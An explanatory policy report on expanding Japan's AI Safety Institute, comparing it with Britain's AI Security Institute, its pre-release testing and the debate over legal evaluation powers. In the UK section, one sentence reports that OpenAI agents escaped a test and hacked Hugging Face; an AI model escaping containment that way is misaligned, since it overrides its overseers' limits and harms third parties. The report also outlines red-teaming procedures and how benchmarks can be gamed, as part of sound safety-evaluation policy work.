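# Should Japan expand its AI Safety Institute into a large UK-style body with evaluation powers?

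## How Japan's institute began and what it could do, 2023 to 2025

An AI safety institute is a government body that works out how to test artificial intelligence (AI) for dangerous or unreliable behaviour and, in some countries, runs the tests. Britain created the first in November 2023. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024 as a small office inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government IT agency, and spent its first two years mainly writing guides for companies. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi set a goal of 200 staff. Japanese officials and politicians have since debated how large the institute should be and whether it should have legal authority over the companies whose AI it examines.

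Evaluation means finding out whether an AI system is safe in stated respects, usually by testing it. The most demanding evaluations are of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and take place before the developer releases the model (pre-release evaluation). A government that wants to run them needs evaluation capacity, which means staff, computers, tools and access to the model. Evaluation powers are the legal authority to make a developer hand over a model or information for testing. An institute can have either without the other, but in its first two years J-AISI had little capacity and no powers.

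### Founding

In May 2023 Japan, then chair of the G7, launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on common rules for advanced AI. By December the G7 leaders had agreed on a framework with guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers. Each country could enforce these by law or leave compliance voluntary, and Japan chose voluntary guidelines. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the British and American governments announced safety institutes to coincide with it. In *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2025), an introduction to its work, J-AISI traces its origin to both the Hiroshima talks and the summit.

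The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the main governing party, feared that other countries had already moved past rule-making to the practical work of securing safety. On 14 December 2023 it published *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), a short list of emergency proposals. One was an AI safety institute spanning the ministries, with experts in national security, cybersecurity and AI. The party wanted it to draw up standards, do research, train people in AI governance and work closely with its American and British counterparts. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered its creation that month, according to the Cabinet Office's slides on strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026).

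The LDP discussed the institute again on 11 April 2024 in a white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略*. The party praised the government for founding the world's third such institute, and Asia's first, but said J-AISI still needed specialists before its work could begin in earnest. J-AISI was to be the national hub for safety evaluation. Its tasks would include studying standards, checking tools and test methods, pooling research from Japan and abroad, writing teaching materials and considering how third-party certification might work. The party asked the government to provide the "necessary" budget and staff.

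Neither LDP paper gave a headcount for J-AISI or proposed that it have authority to test companies' models. The white paper called on the government to legislate a minimal framework for AI models that pose extremely large risks, but did not connect this recommendation with the new institute.

### An office shared among many bodies

J-AISI is more a network than a single organisation. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, including the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency, the police and the ministries of health and defence. Five technical bodies also take part: the IPA, the communications institute NICT, the science institute RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and the industrial research institute AIST. The secretariat sits in the IPA, which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. A council under the Cabinet Office sets government policy for J-AISI, and a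 steering committee under the institute's director assesses its projects.

The director, Akiko Murakami, came from industry and still works there. J-AISI's overview of itself, *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026), lists her as a current executive of the insurer Sompo Japan and, since 2025, as group chief data officer of its parent company, so the directorship is in practice a part-time post.

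Other staff also work for two bodies. A May 2025 conference paper by 築地, 柏田 and colleagues (2025), *AISI国際ネットワークにおける共同テスト演習について*, is about joint tests by an international network of safety institutes. The Cabinet Office counts this area of work among J-AISI's main achievements. Only two of the paper's seven authors list J-AISI as an affiliation, and both also list another employer. The other five work for a private company, the University of Tokyo and NII.

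In a January presentation, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI) 概要と2024-25成果* (2026), the secretariat listed its formal duties as carrying out surveys and considering standards for safety evaluation, considering methods for conducting it, and working with foreign counterparts. The list does not include testing a particular company's model. The omission fits poorly with the Cabinet Office's description of J-AISI as a public third-party body that verifies AI safety from an expert and neutral position.

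### The guide to evaluation

J-AISI's main product is the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024), first published in September 2024. A March 2025 revision added checks for systems that handle images. The current edition, *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), dates from 7 July 2026 and covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out actions with some independence.

In the guide, J-AISI defines AI safety evaluation as determining whether an AI system is appropriate from the standpoint of AI safety. It divides AI safety into six elements: a human-centred approach, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. It turns these into "perspectives", headings under which a company can examine a system containing a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Ten perspectives apply to LLM systems in general, and an eleventh applies to agents.

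| Perspective | What the company checks |
|---|---|
| Control of harmful output | Whether the system withholds help with crime, terrorism or weapons, and avoids abusive language |
| False information and manipulation | Whether answers are accurate, and whether the system steers users against their own interests |
| Fairness and inclusion | Whether output is free of harmful bias and easy for all users to understand |
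| High-risk and unintended use | Whether people stay safe when someone uses the system in a risky setting or outside its purpose |
| Privacy protection | Whether the system keeps personal information from leaking |
| Security | Whether attacks or faulty settings could expose secrets, or alter or stop the system |
| Explainability | Whether users can see the grounds for an answer, so far as is technically reasonable |
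| Robustness | Whether output stays stable when the input is unexpected |
| Data quality | Whether the data are accurate, balanced and of known origin |
| Verifiability | Whether logs and documents allow someone to check how the system came about and how it behaves |
| Observation and control (agents) | Whether people can follow what an agent does, inside and outside the system, and stop it |

J-AISI wrote the guide for companies that develop AI or provide it to others. It expects the managers in charge of a system to do most of the evaluating. Managers at the developer do this while the company prepares data and builds the model, and managers at the provider do it when their company builds the model into a product. J-AISI says companies should evaluate repeatedly, including after the system is in use. For objectivity, it recommends bringing in experts who did not work on the system, from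 inside or outside the company. It treats outside evaluation as a supplement and notes that the practice is still spreading in Japan.

For example, a letting agency might build a chatbot to answer tenants' questions in Japanese. The chatbot would use another company's language model and search the agency's contracts and notices before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

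To test for false information, the agency's staff write typical questions with correct answers and put the questions to the chatbot. For this type of system, J-AISI suggests checking whether the reply addresses the question, whether the search found a relevant document, whether the reply agrees with that document, and whether the document agrees with the correct answer. Together, these checks help locate a fault. If the chatbot gives the wrong notice period even though the search found the right contract, the model has misread the contract. If the search found an old contract, the agency has to fix the search. J-AISI also cautions that the documents and the staff's answers must be accurate.

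To test robustness, the staff ask the chatbot the same question several times, then reword it, then add typing errors and variant spellings. Variant spellings matter in Japanese, where people write the word for moving house as 引っ越し, 引越し or 引越. A tenant should get the same answer about the deposit whichever form they use. To check for harmful output, the staff try to get the chatbot to insult applicants of a certain nationality, see whether it refuses, and score how offensive its replies are.

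The sample checks have no pass mark. J-AISI suggests that the company ask whether its scores show a problem, but lets the company decide what counts as one. The letting agency would run the whole exercise itself or hire someone to do it, without J-AISI's involvement. It would learn something useful about its own product, but very little about what a skilled attacker could do with the underlying model.

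### The red teaming guide

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker or misuser would. J-AISI published a companion guide to red teaming, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024), in the same month as the first guide. For the March 2025 revision, it red-teamed a system with retrieval-augmented generation and described the procedure in detail.

The English summary of that revision, the *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), has fifteen steps in three stages:

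- **Planning and preparation.** The company decides to hold the exercise and forms a red team of people who will plan and conduct the attacks and experts on AI systems. It finds the budget, hires outsiders if it lacks the skills, and draws up a plan. It then warns the departments concerned and settles whom to call if something breaks.
- **Planning and conducting attacks.** The team first writes risk scenarios, working from the system's design, the way people use it, the information it must protect and the perspectives in the evaluation guide. From these it develops specific attack scenarios, carries them out and keeps records. Afterwards it deletes temporary accounts and restores any settings it had relaxed.
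- **Reporting and improvement.** The team analyses the results and has the system's managers check its report for factual errors. The managers write the final report, rank the repairs by urgency and risk, and follow them up, if necessary with another round of red teaming.

J-AISI advises companies to hold the first exercise before release and to repeat it periodically. Here too the company examines its own system.

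### The dataset and the automated tool

The Cabinet Office credits NII with a dataset for making the output of Japanese language models safer, which J-AISI then supplied to other countries under its own name. It does not name the dataset, but the description fits the AnswerCarefully dataset (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, *AnswerCarefully*, 2025). That dataset has 1,800 questions that call for care in answering, each with a reference answer. People wrote the questions by hand to reflect life in Japan. Developers can use the pairs to train or grade a model, and Suzuki and colleagues used them to grade 12 Japanese models. They later added English translations to help researchers elsewhere build similar sets.

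Four of the six authors work at NII, one works at a company, and one at Kagoshima University. Satoshi Sekine, one of the four at NII, is also a deputy director of J-AISI. The dataset's first version, with 945 entries, came out in April 2024, two months after J-AISI opened. According to *LLM-jp* (2024), a paper on the joint research project behind the dataset, no Japanese dataset for LLM safety had existed before.

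A company that wants to follow the guides must first turn general perspectives into concrete test questions, which takes expertise and much trial and error. The automated tool, the AI Safety Evaluation Environment, supplies such questions and runs part of the evaluation. J-AISI released it in September 2025 as free, open-source software so that companies can adapt the code and data to their own products. About ten companies joined a task force the next month to suggest improvements. The group's report, *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版）* (2026), states the aim as a balance between unsafe AI and AI so cautious and costly that nobody wants it.

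In its annual report, the *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), J-AISI wrote that "we developed" the tool. The Cabinet Office states that J-AISI commissioned it from the electronics company NEC and others and published it under its own name. Both statements can be true, since an institute can specify a tool and pay someone else to write it. But commissioning software does not give an institute engineers who can test a frontier model.

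### People and money

In January 2026 the secretariat counted 20 dedicated staff, or a little over 30 people including those who also held other posts at the IPA. Three ministries had sent officials on temporary postings. In April the Cabinet Office put the number at 31, including people shared with the IPA and RIKEN, compared with roughly 200 at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

The Cabinet Office listed a budget of 380 million yen alongside that headcount, from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. A supplementary budget is extra money voted during the fiscal year, and it does not automatically continue into later years. Such funding can pay for a guide or a software contract, but it is a weak basis for permanent jobs. In January 2026, the secretariat asked to recruit people from the private sector into stable employment instead of fixed-term contracts.

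### The Cabinet Office's assessment

In the slides of 7 April 2026, the Cabinet Office said that J-AISI had lacked the research staff and resources to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself, while institutes abroad had dedicated test facilities and computers and examined frontier models before release. J-AISI used the work of Japan's national research institutes, which had expertise in AI safety, but did not direct them, and it had recently begun to hire private contractors. It also did no national-security analysis of AI, such as looking for deliberate malfunctions, attempts to sway users' opinions or hidden points of entry for an attacker. The Cabinet Office attributed all this to a shortage of people and money, and concluded that J-AISI had ended up producing only guides for companies.

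The Cabinet Office was arguing for expansion, and "only guides" is somewhat harsh on an institute that had run a red teaming exercise and taken part in joint tests with foreign counterparts. But J-AISI's annual report supports the main point. It covers guides, standards work, working groups and international meetings at length, and lists no pre-release evaluation of a frontier model.

J-AISI's explanation is broader than the Cabinet Office's. Both reported difficulty finding specialists, which J-AISI attributed to limits on civil servants' pay and the general scarcity of AI experts. But J-AISI also said that its structure as a "virtual organization" spread over many bodies made it slow to respond, because it had to work under several sets of rules for handling information and several layers of oversight. A larger budget alone would not fix this. Neither J-AISI nor the Cabinet Office cited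 a lack of evaluation powers as a reason the institute had not tested frontier models.

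## What the UK institute has and what it lacks

UK AISI tests frontier models, which J-AISI had not done in its first two years, and in many cases it tests them before their developers release them. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. Rough (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, described its main job as testing new models for potentially harmful capabilities before and after release. UK AISI has specialists, computers and the cooperation of the leading AI companies, but no legal power to make any company take part.

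### Staff, money and computers

In September 2025 UK AISI had more than 200 staff and was aiming for 300, according to a comparison by Japan's Cabinet Office. About 90 were experts, among them university professors and former employees of Google and OpenAI. More than half of the staff therefore did other work, so a target of 200 people for Japan does not specify how many of them could test a model.

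UK AISI competes for these specialists with the companies it examines, and pays less. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) nevertheless credits it with bringing top technical talent into government. J-AISI has blamed its hiring trouble on civil-service pay limits. The British case suggests that a government need not match the companies' salaries, though it probably has to offer something else, such as early access to new models and a chance to be heard by ministers.

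UK AISI has had both. Until the end of September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then gave up both full-time posts for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). UK AISI also has a simpler structure than J-AISI, describing itself on its website as a directorate of a single ministry, the science ministry.

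UK AISI's starting budget was £100 million. The Japanese Cabinet Office converts this to about 20 billion yen, more than fifty times J-AISI's budget, although the British figure was start-up money and not one year's spending. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, as a total and not an annual sum. The £500 million cited in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) is not UK AISI's budget, because it includes cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

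UK AISI has priority access to the large amounts of computing power that large tests need. The Japanese Cabinet Office lists this alongside the institute's privileged access to leading models. A government can buy the computers, but access to closed models has to come from their developers.

### How a pre-release evaluation works

A pre-release evaluation usually goes through these steps:

1. UK AISI and the developer agree on what the institute may test and on what terms.
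2. The developer lets the institute's staff use the model while it is still private.
3. The staff test what the model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network or help someone make a chemical weapon. They also red-team its safeguards.
4. They report their findings to the developer in private, since a public account of a working attack would help attackers.
5. The developer decides whether to fix the problems, and whether to delay the release.
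6. UK AISI or the developer may publish some of the results, usually without the details that a misuser would need.

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. But the developer decides whether to hand over the model and whether to act on the findings. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ.

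UK AISI runs many of its tests with Inspect, a free software framework it wrote. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a rule for scoring the results. In a hacking test, for instance, the task might be to find a secret string of text on a practice computer. Inspect gives the model instructions and tools, runs its commands in a sealed-off environment, and checks whether the model has found the string. It also keeps a log so testers can see where an attempt failed. Because the parts are separate, testers can run a new model on the same tasks as an old one and compare the scores.

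Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States, already use Inspect. They do not have to write the basic software themselves, but they still need people who can design hard tasks and judge whether a failure is due to the model's limits or a badly designed test.

The AI Security Institute recently compared the cyberattack skills of leading open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download and run, with those of leading closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. It measured how far the open-weight models lagged by how much earlier closed models of similar ability had come out. For two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the gap was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

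This result can help a government plan its defences. If testers find a dangerous hacking skill in a new closed model, they can expect an open-weight model to match it within months, and developers cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. The figures apply only to cyber skills, and the gap may differ in other fields. UK AISI did not need any company's permission to test the open-weight models, because their developers had already published them. Any institute with enough skilled staff and computers could test them too.

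Even a well-equipped institute cannot certify that a frontier model is safe. In November 2026, UK AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations". They saw no reliable proof that these methods would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

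### Seventeen days without assured access

UK AISI is a research organisation, not a regulator. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, made a similar commitment. Rough noted that the government had not introduced such a law by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, mainly against illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power either.

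The weakness of this position became clear in September 2026. In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) had reported that the US administration had begun deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked the two companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their reviews. The aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partner countries, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

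The White House may not have been the only obstacle. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had for the second time in a month declined to submit a model to UK AISI.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn its request. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI would keep its early access, which he said the government had worked closely with Washington to secure. He also said that Google had given the institute access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, which the company was withholding from the public over safety concerns. His remarks appear in Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

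The interruption was short, and the White House had asked only for a delay. But a pre-release test is useful only if it comes early enough for the developer to act on it, and a delay of two or three weeks could use up much of that time. The episode also showed that UK AISI depends on the US government as well as on the companies. More staff would not have helped, since the institute already had people ready to test the models.

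It is less clear that a British law would have helped. A legal duty would have given the companies a reason to refuse the White House's request, but it could also have left them facing conflicting demands from the two governments. Britain got its access back through diplomacy.

### The argument over legal powers

Members of Parliament were already questioning the voluntary system. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole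 AI supply chain.

The fullest case for legislation came on 18 November from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. In October it had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on how they work with UK AISI. It found ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of evaluation powers, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, of compulsory incident reports, and of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

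A country could adopt any one of these powers without the others. A right to obtain models would help Britain learn more about them but would not let it stop a release. A power to halt deployment would be hard to use well if officials had no right to examine the model first. The committee wants the government to address every gap, and says a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable.

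Any such law would have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledged, most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could still make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers. That would give a developer a reason to cooperate before a launch, but much less reason to hand over a model it used only internally. Google gave UK AISI access to Gemini 4 Argon, an unreleased model, though it had no legal duty to do so.

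The argument for keeping the system voluntary is mostly about trust. A company's engineers may speak more freely to fellow researchers than to officials who can punish their employer. Under a legal duty, the company might hand over the model and the required documents but stop volunteering early warnings or help with the tests. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The business committee credited voluntary cooperation with making UK AISI's work possible, and wanted to protect that cooperation as well as legislate.

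The September episode weakens this argument without refuting it. UK AISI stopped receiving the models once the White House objected, despite the trust between it and the companies. But nobody has shown that the companies would share as much with a regulator. Britain could give the legal powers to a separate body, perhaps like the one the human rights committee wants, and leave UK AISI as a research organisation. The two would then have to agree how much of what UK AISI learned in confidence it could share with the regulator.

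Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that privileged access is no longer secure, and conclude that UK AISI should go beyond pre-release testing and support British firms that check AI systems for customers. Inspect could become those firms' standard tool, and UK AISI could help set the requirements for checking systems used in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify firms that meet them. They also propose research on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Ministers would have to widen the institute's remit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff.

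Part of this plan would bring UK AISI closer to J-AISI, which began by helping companies examine their own products. It would also make UK AISI less dependent on a few American laboratories. But it would not replace pre-release testing, because a firm that checks a hospital's AI system learns little about an unreleased model.

On 30 November Burnham called for independent experts to check whether developers are managing their risks, and suggested to a parliamentary committee that these experts might work inside the laboratories. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the exchange. The accompanying announcement includes no legal duty to submit models. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also said UK AISI would publish proposals for international standards.

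### What another country could copy

Inspect is the easiest part to copy, since it is free. Recruitment is harder, but a government can hire from universities and AI companies, relax its pay rules, and provide steady funding and enough computing. An institute with these resources could test open-weight models straight away, and closed models once they were on sale, as far as the developers' terms of use allowed. It could advise ministers on the results without new legal powers.

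Early access to closed models does not depend on an institute's size. According to 2024 figures from Japan's Cabinet Office, the American counterpart of UK AISI had about 30 people and a budget of $10 million. But it had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. Its advantage was belonging to the government of the country where both companies are based.

Britain's advantages are also hard to reproduce. It opened the first such institute and has had three years to build a reputation with developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the weekend before his November statement, and in October his government persuaded Washington to change course.

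Other countries may be able to use some of what Britain has built. Burnham said in November that he was opening UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to them. British staff could help a newer institute design tests and train its evaluators, but developers would still decide whether to let it examine their unreleased models.

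## The plan to expand, October 2025 to September 2026

In October 2025 J-AISI signed a memorandum with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. This was a first step towards the kind of cooperation with developers that UK AISI depends on. In December the LDP proposed doubling J-AISI's staff, and Prime Minister Takaichi set a goal of 200. The government then gave the institute 8.8 billion yen, but in July 2026 even the doubling was still a plan.

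### The memorandum with Anthropic

J-AISI and Anthropic signed the memorandum on 29 October 2025, the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Takaichi. According to the Cabinet Office, they agreed to share information and good practice on evaluating models, to develop tools and benchmarks, and to exchange views on trends in AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a method for scoring the results.

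The Cabinet Office's summary of the agreement's main terms does not mention access to unreleased models. The agreement therefore appears weaker than the American institute's agreements on pre-release tests, though it could still lead to them. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office listed evaluating new products from companies that have signed memoranda as a future task for J-AISI. In July the Cabinet Office, in *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), and J-AISI each published an overview of the institute's work, and neither includes a pre-release test of a frontier model.

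### The December targets

The LDP's AI subcommittee discussed J-AISI on 26 November 2025 with the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, and the Cabinet Office. On 19 December the party published an emergency proposal, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025). The party wanted developers around the world to commission J-AISI to evaluate their frontier models before announcing or supplying them. J-AISI would at first rely on other public agencies and private organisations for this work, and build its own technical capacity later. It would also sign agreements with the leading developers and get better at evaluating cybersecurity.

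The party asked the government to:

- take UK AISI as the benchmark for the quality and number of staff, and quickly raise J-AISI's staff from 30 to 60;
- have every ministry second people to J-AISI, with several from each ministry involved in digital policy;
- let J-AISI hire Japanese and foreign experts on its own authority, and pay them more than civil servants;
- make the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor of J-AISI's work, and have it and the economy ministry pay stable operating grants;
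- consider hosting an international AI summit soon.

Developers commission tests by choice, so the LDP was asking for an institute that companies would want to use. The party's proposal contained no evaluation powers.

Takaichi went further on the same day, telling the AI minister, Kimi Onoda, and the economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, to gather people from every ministry, from industry and from universities, aiming for a 200-person organisation on the scale of Britain's. The Cabinet Office's record of the instruction includes no deadline.

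The government's first AI Basic Plan, its main statement of AI policy, dates from the same month. *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), a Cabinet Office paper on revising the plan, quotes the plan's passage on J-AISI. In that passage, the government promised to use UK AISI's size as a benchmark and to roughly double J-AISI's staff immediately. Doubling the staff matches the LDP's figure of 60, while the figure of 200 came from Takaichi.

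### What the 8.8 billion yen buys

The government provided the 8.8 billion yen in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025. This was about 23 times the 380 million yen J-AISI had received from the previous year's supplementary budget. In its January slides on the LDP's proposal, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, the Cabinet Office planned to move the money to the economy ministry on 30 January 2026. The ministry would then pass it to the IPA.

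In April the Cabinet Office listed four uses for the money:

- J-AISI would develop evaluation methods, mainly for the safety of output in Japanese, and supply them to companies.
- It would write safety guidelines for AI agents and develop tools for checking them.
- It would pay the industrial research institute AIST to study the safety of robots that work alongside people, and to prepare guidelines and international standards.
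- It would study how to evaluate frontier models, agents and AI-controlled machines in advance, as a step towards a dedicated test facility.

The fourth item comes closest to UK AISI's work, but it pays for preparation and does not commit J-AISI to testing any particular model.

The economy ministry's January plan for J-AISI sets targets for part of this work. By March 2027 the institute is to produce one guide and one testing tool for the newest AI systems, three datasets, one evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems. The IPA would contract much of the work out to companies. The ministry says it wants to raise private investment in AI, reasoning that companies will spend more once they can check that a system is safe. The plan sets no target for the number of frontier models tested or engineers hired.

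J-AISI could meet all these targets and still be unable to examine a frontier model as UK AISI does. The contracts would give it better tools, but the contractors would keep much of the experience of building them.

### Thirteen secondments and a roadmap to 100

In mid-February 2026 the Cabinet Office began asking ministries for staff. It wanted 13 mid-ranking officials to start between April and July and stay for one or two years, though it had not settled the number by April.

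| Work | Officials sought |
|---|---:|
| Safety guidelines for fields such as health, robotics, finance and education; data quality; certification | 5 |
| Running the institute, including planning, accounts, contracts and personnel | 3 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Work with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Surveys of how people use AI, including improper development and use | 1 |

Few of these officials would test models. The Cabinet Office said J-AISI was separately hiring technical staff, mostly researchers. If all 13 officials arrived and nobody left, the staff would grow from 31 to 44, and J-AISI would need another 16 people to reach 60.

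The Cabinet Office's April roadmap appears to put J-AISI's staff at 60 in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 in fiscal 2028, which ends in March 2029. In the meantime, J-AISI would build a test environment and begin evaluating, among other things, whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons, produce deepfakes or infringe copyright.

No stage of the roadmap reaches 200 staff, and the Cabinet Office did not explain the gap. Takaichi's goal may be meant for after 2029. Officials could also get closer to 200 by counting more people from outside the secretariat, since the figure of 31 already includes shared staff. But 200 people who mostly worked elsewhere would give J-AISI much less evaluation capacity than UK AISI has.

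Progress in the first half of 2026 was slow. The Cabinet Office gave the same headcount of 31 in January and April, so either the staff had not grown or nobody had updated the figure. In its July overview, it still described the doubling as a plan.

The Cabinet Office had not become a joint supervisor of the IPA by then either. It said in January that this would require a change in the law, and in April that the government needed to consider the matter by the end of spring. On 1 July, J-AISI still did not list the Cabinet Office among the IPA's supervisors.

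### What the white paper and the revised plan added

The cybersecurity part of the proposal became more urgent in April 2026, when Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, proved able to find large numbers of unknown flaws in major software. Anthropic held the model back from public release. In its white paper of 19 May, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), the LDP discussed the model and asked the national cybersecurity office to use J-AISI's knowledge and contacts to help banks and infrastructure companies strengthen their defences.

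The white paper repeated the December demands for J-AISI but set no new staffing target for it. It asked the government to at least double the staff of the Cabinet Office's AI policy office, which runs the AI Act. The party also wanted the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for malicious companies that ignore requests under Article 16 of that law, which covers investigations and advice. It argued that in an emergency Japan should not know less than the American, European and Chinese governments, which have wider powers to obtain information. The penalties would support the government's requests for information, but the party did not propose a right for J-AISI to test models.

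A month later the government published a draft of the revised AI Basic Plan, promising more cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers against misuse, with Mythos in mind, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). The cabinet adopted the final version, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), on 14 July. The Cabinet Office's one-page summary includes strengthening J-AISI under international cooperation, but gives no staff number or date.

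### The "Japan model"

In April the Cabinet Office also described how a larger J-AISI should work. It sorted other countries' approaches into three groups and wanted to combine the best of each in a "Japan model" rather than copy Britain. Britain and the United States build evaluation capacity inside government. The European Union relies on law and market rules. Singapore, Canada and South Korea work through open-source software and their research communities.

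Under this model, J-AISI would build benchmarks with companies, research institutes and ministries. Companies would use them to check their own products, much as they already use J-AISI's guides. The government would keep some capacity to run evaluations itself, and J-AISI would give technical help with any needed guidelines or laws. Murakami's *JAI-Trust* (2026) presents an early example, a project to build safety and security benchmarks for Japanese generative AI.

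For example, a hospital software company might want to know whether its AI assistant reveals patients' records. With a shared benchmark, it would not have to invent its own questions and scoring method, and its customers could compare the assistant's score with those of rival products. J-AISI could improve the questions using feedback from many companies, and a certification body could later use them too. A staff of 60 could support far more companies this way than by testing each product itself.

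The approach also suits Japan's industrial strategy. The government wants Japanese companies to concentrate on industry-specific AI and robots. Health and robotics companies know their own risks better than a central institute does. Tests in Japanese also fill a gap, because foreign institutes have little reason to develop them.

But a company that tests itself wants a good result, and a known benchmark is easy to prepare for. The economy ministry's plan calls for one set of questions and answers for training and a closely similar set for evaluation. A developer could train its model on the first set and score well on the second without making the model safe against unfamiliar attacks. J-AISI could reduce this problem by keeping some questions secret and replacing them often, but that requires permanent staff.

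Benchmarks are also a poor way to discover new dangers. A fixed set of questions tests for risks its writers thought of. Finding out what an AI model like Mythos can do takes skilled people who change their approach as they learn. The institutional model's value for frontier AI therefore depends on how much evaluation capacity the state keeps for itself. The Cabinet Office plans to have some, but has not said how many of the 60 or 100 staff would provide it.

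### The arguments over size

Supporters of expansion point to risks that J-AISI's guides do not address. The economy ministry says Japan lacks a proper system for responding when advanced AI causes an incident that is hard to explain, and that this could discourage companies from using AI. The LDP adds that Japan's specialised AI and robots will depend on underlying models whose safety somebody has to check. Both arguments support having more skilled testers, but they do not show that the right number is 200. That figure seems to be based on the size of UK AISI rather than on an estimate of the work to be done in Japan.

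Members of a government working group that discussed J-AISI in February and March 2026 raised doubts, mostly about how much it could do and in what order. The Cabinet Office recorded their comments without naming the speakers. No member opposed expansion in the recorded comments.

The 8.8 billion yen is one-off funding. If each employee cost 15 million yen a year, including overheads, a staff of 200 would cost 3 billion yen a year. The full sum would cover that for just under three years, but J-AISI is spending much of it on contracts. The LDP proposes a stable operating grant from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry, and the Cabinet Office has said it is looking for long-term funding.

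Regular budgets do not yet show funding on that scale. For fiscal 2026 the Cabinet Office requested 680 million yen to help J-AISI and its partners make AI agents secure, according to *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. Spent entirely on staff, that would pay for about 45 people at the same assumed cost per person. For fiscal 2027 the ministries requested a record total of about 143 trillion yen, according to Japan Today's *Japan FY2027 budget requests to hit new high of about ¥143 tril*. It is unclear how much of that is for J-AISI.

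Experts are also scarce. A working group member warned that companies train AI specialists only to lose them to better-paying rivals, and called for a proper career path. The economy ministry and the IPA were to change J-AISI's pay rules to allow higher and more flexible salaries. The Cabinet Office also wants researchers to see a period at J-AISI as a way to advance their careers. But J-AISI cannot yet attract them with early access to frontier models, as UK AISI can.

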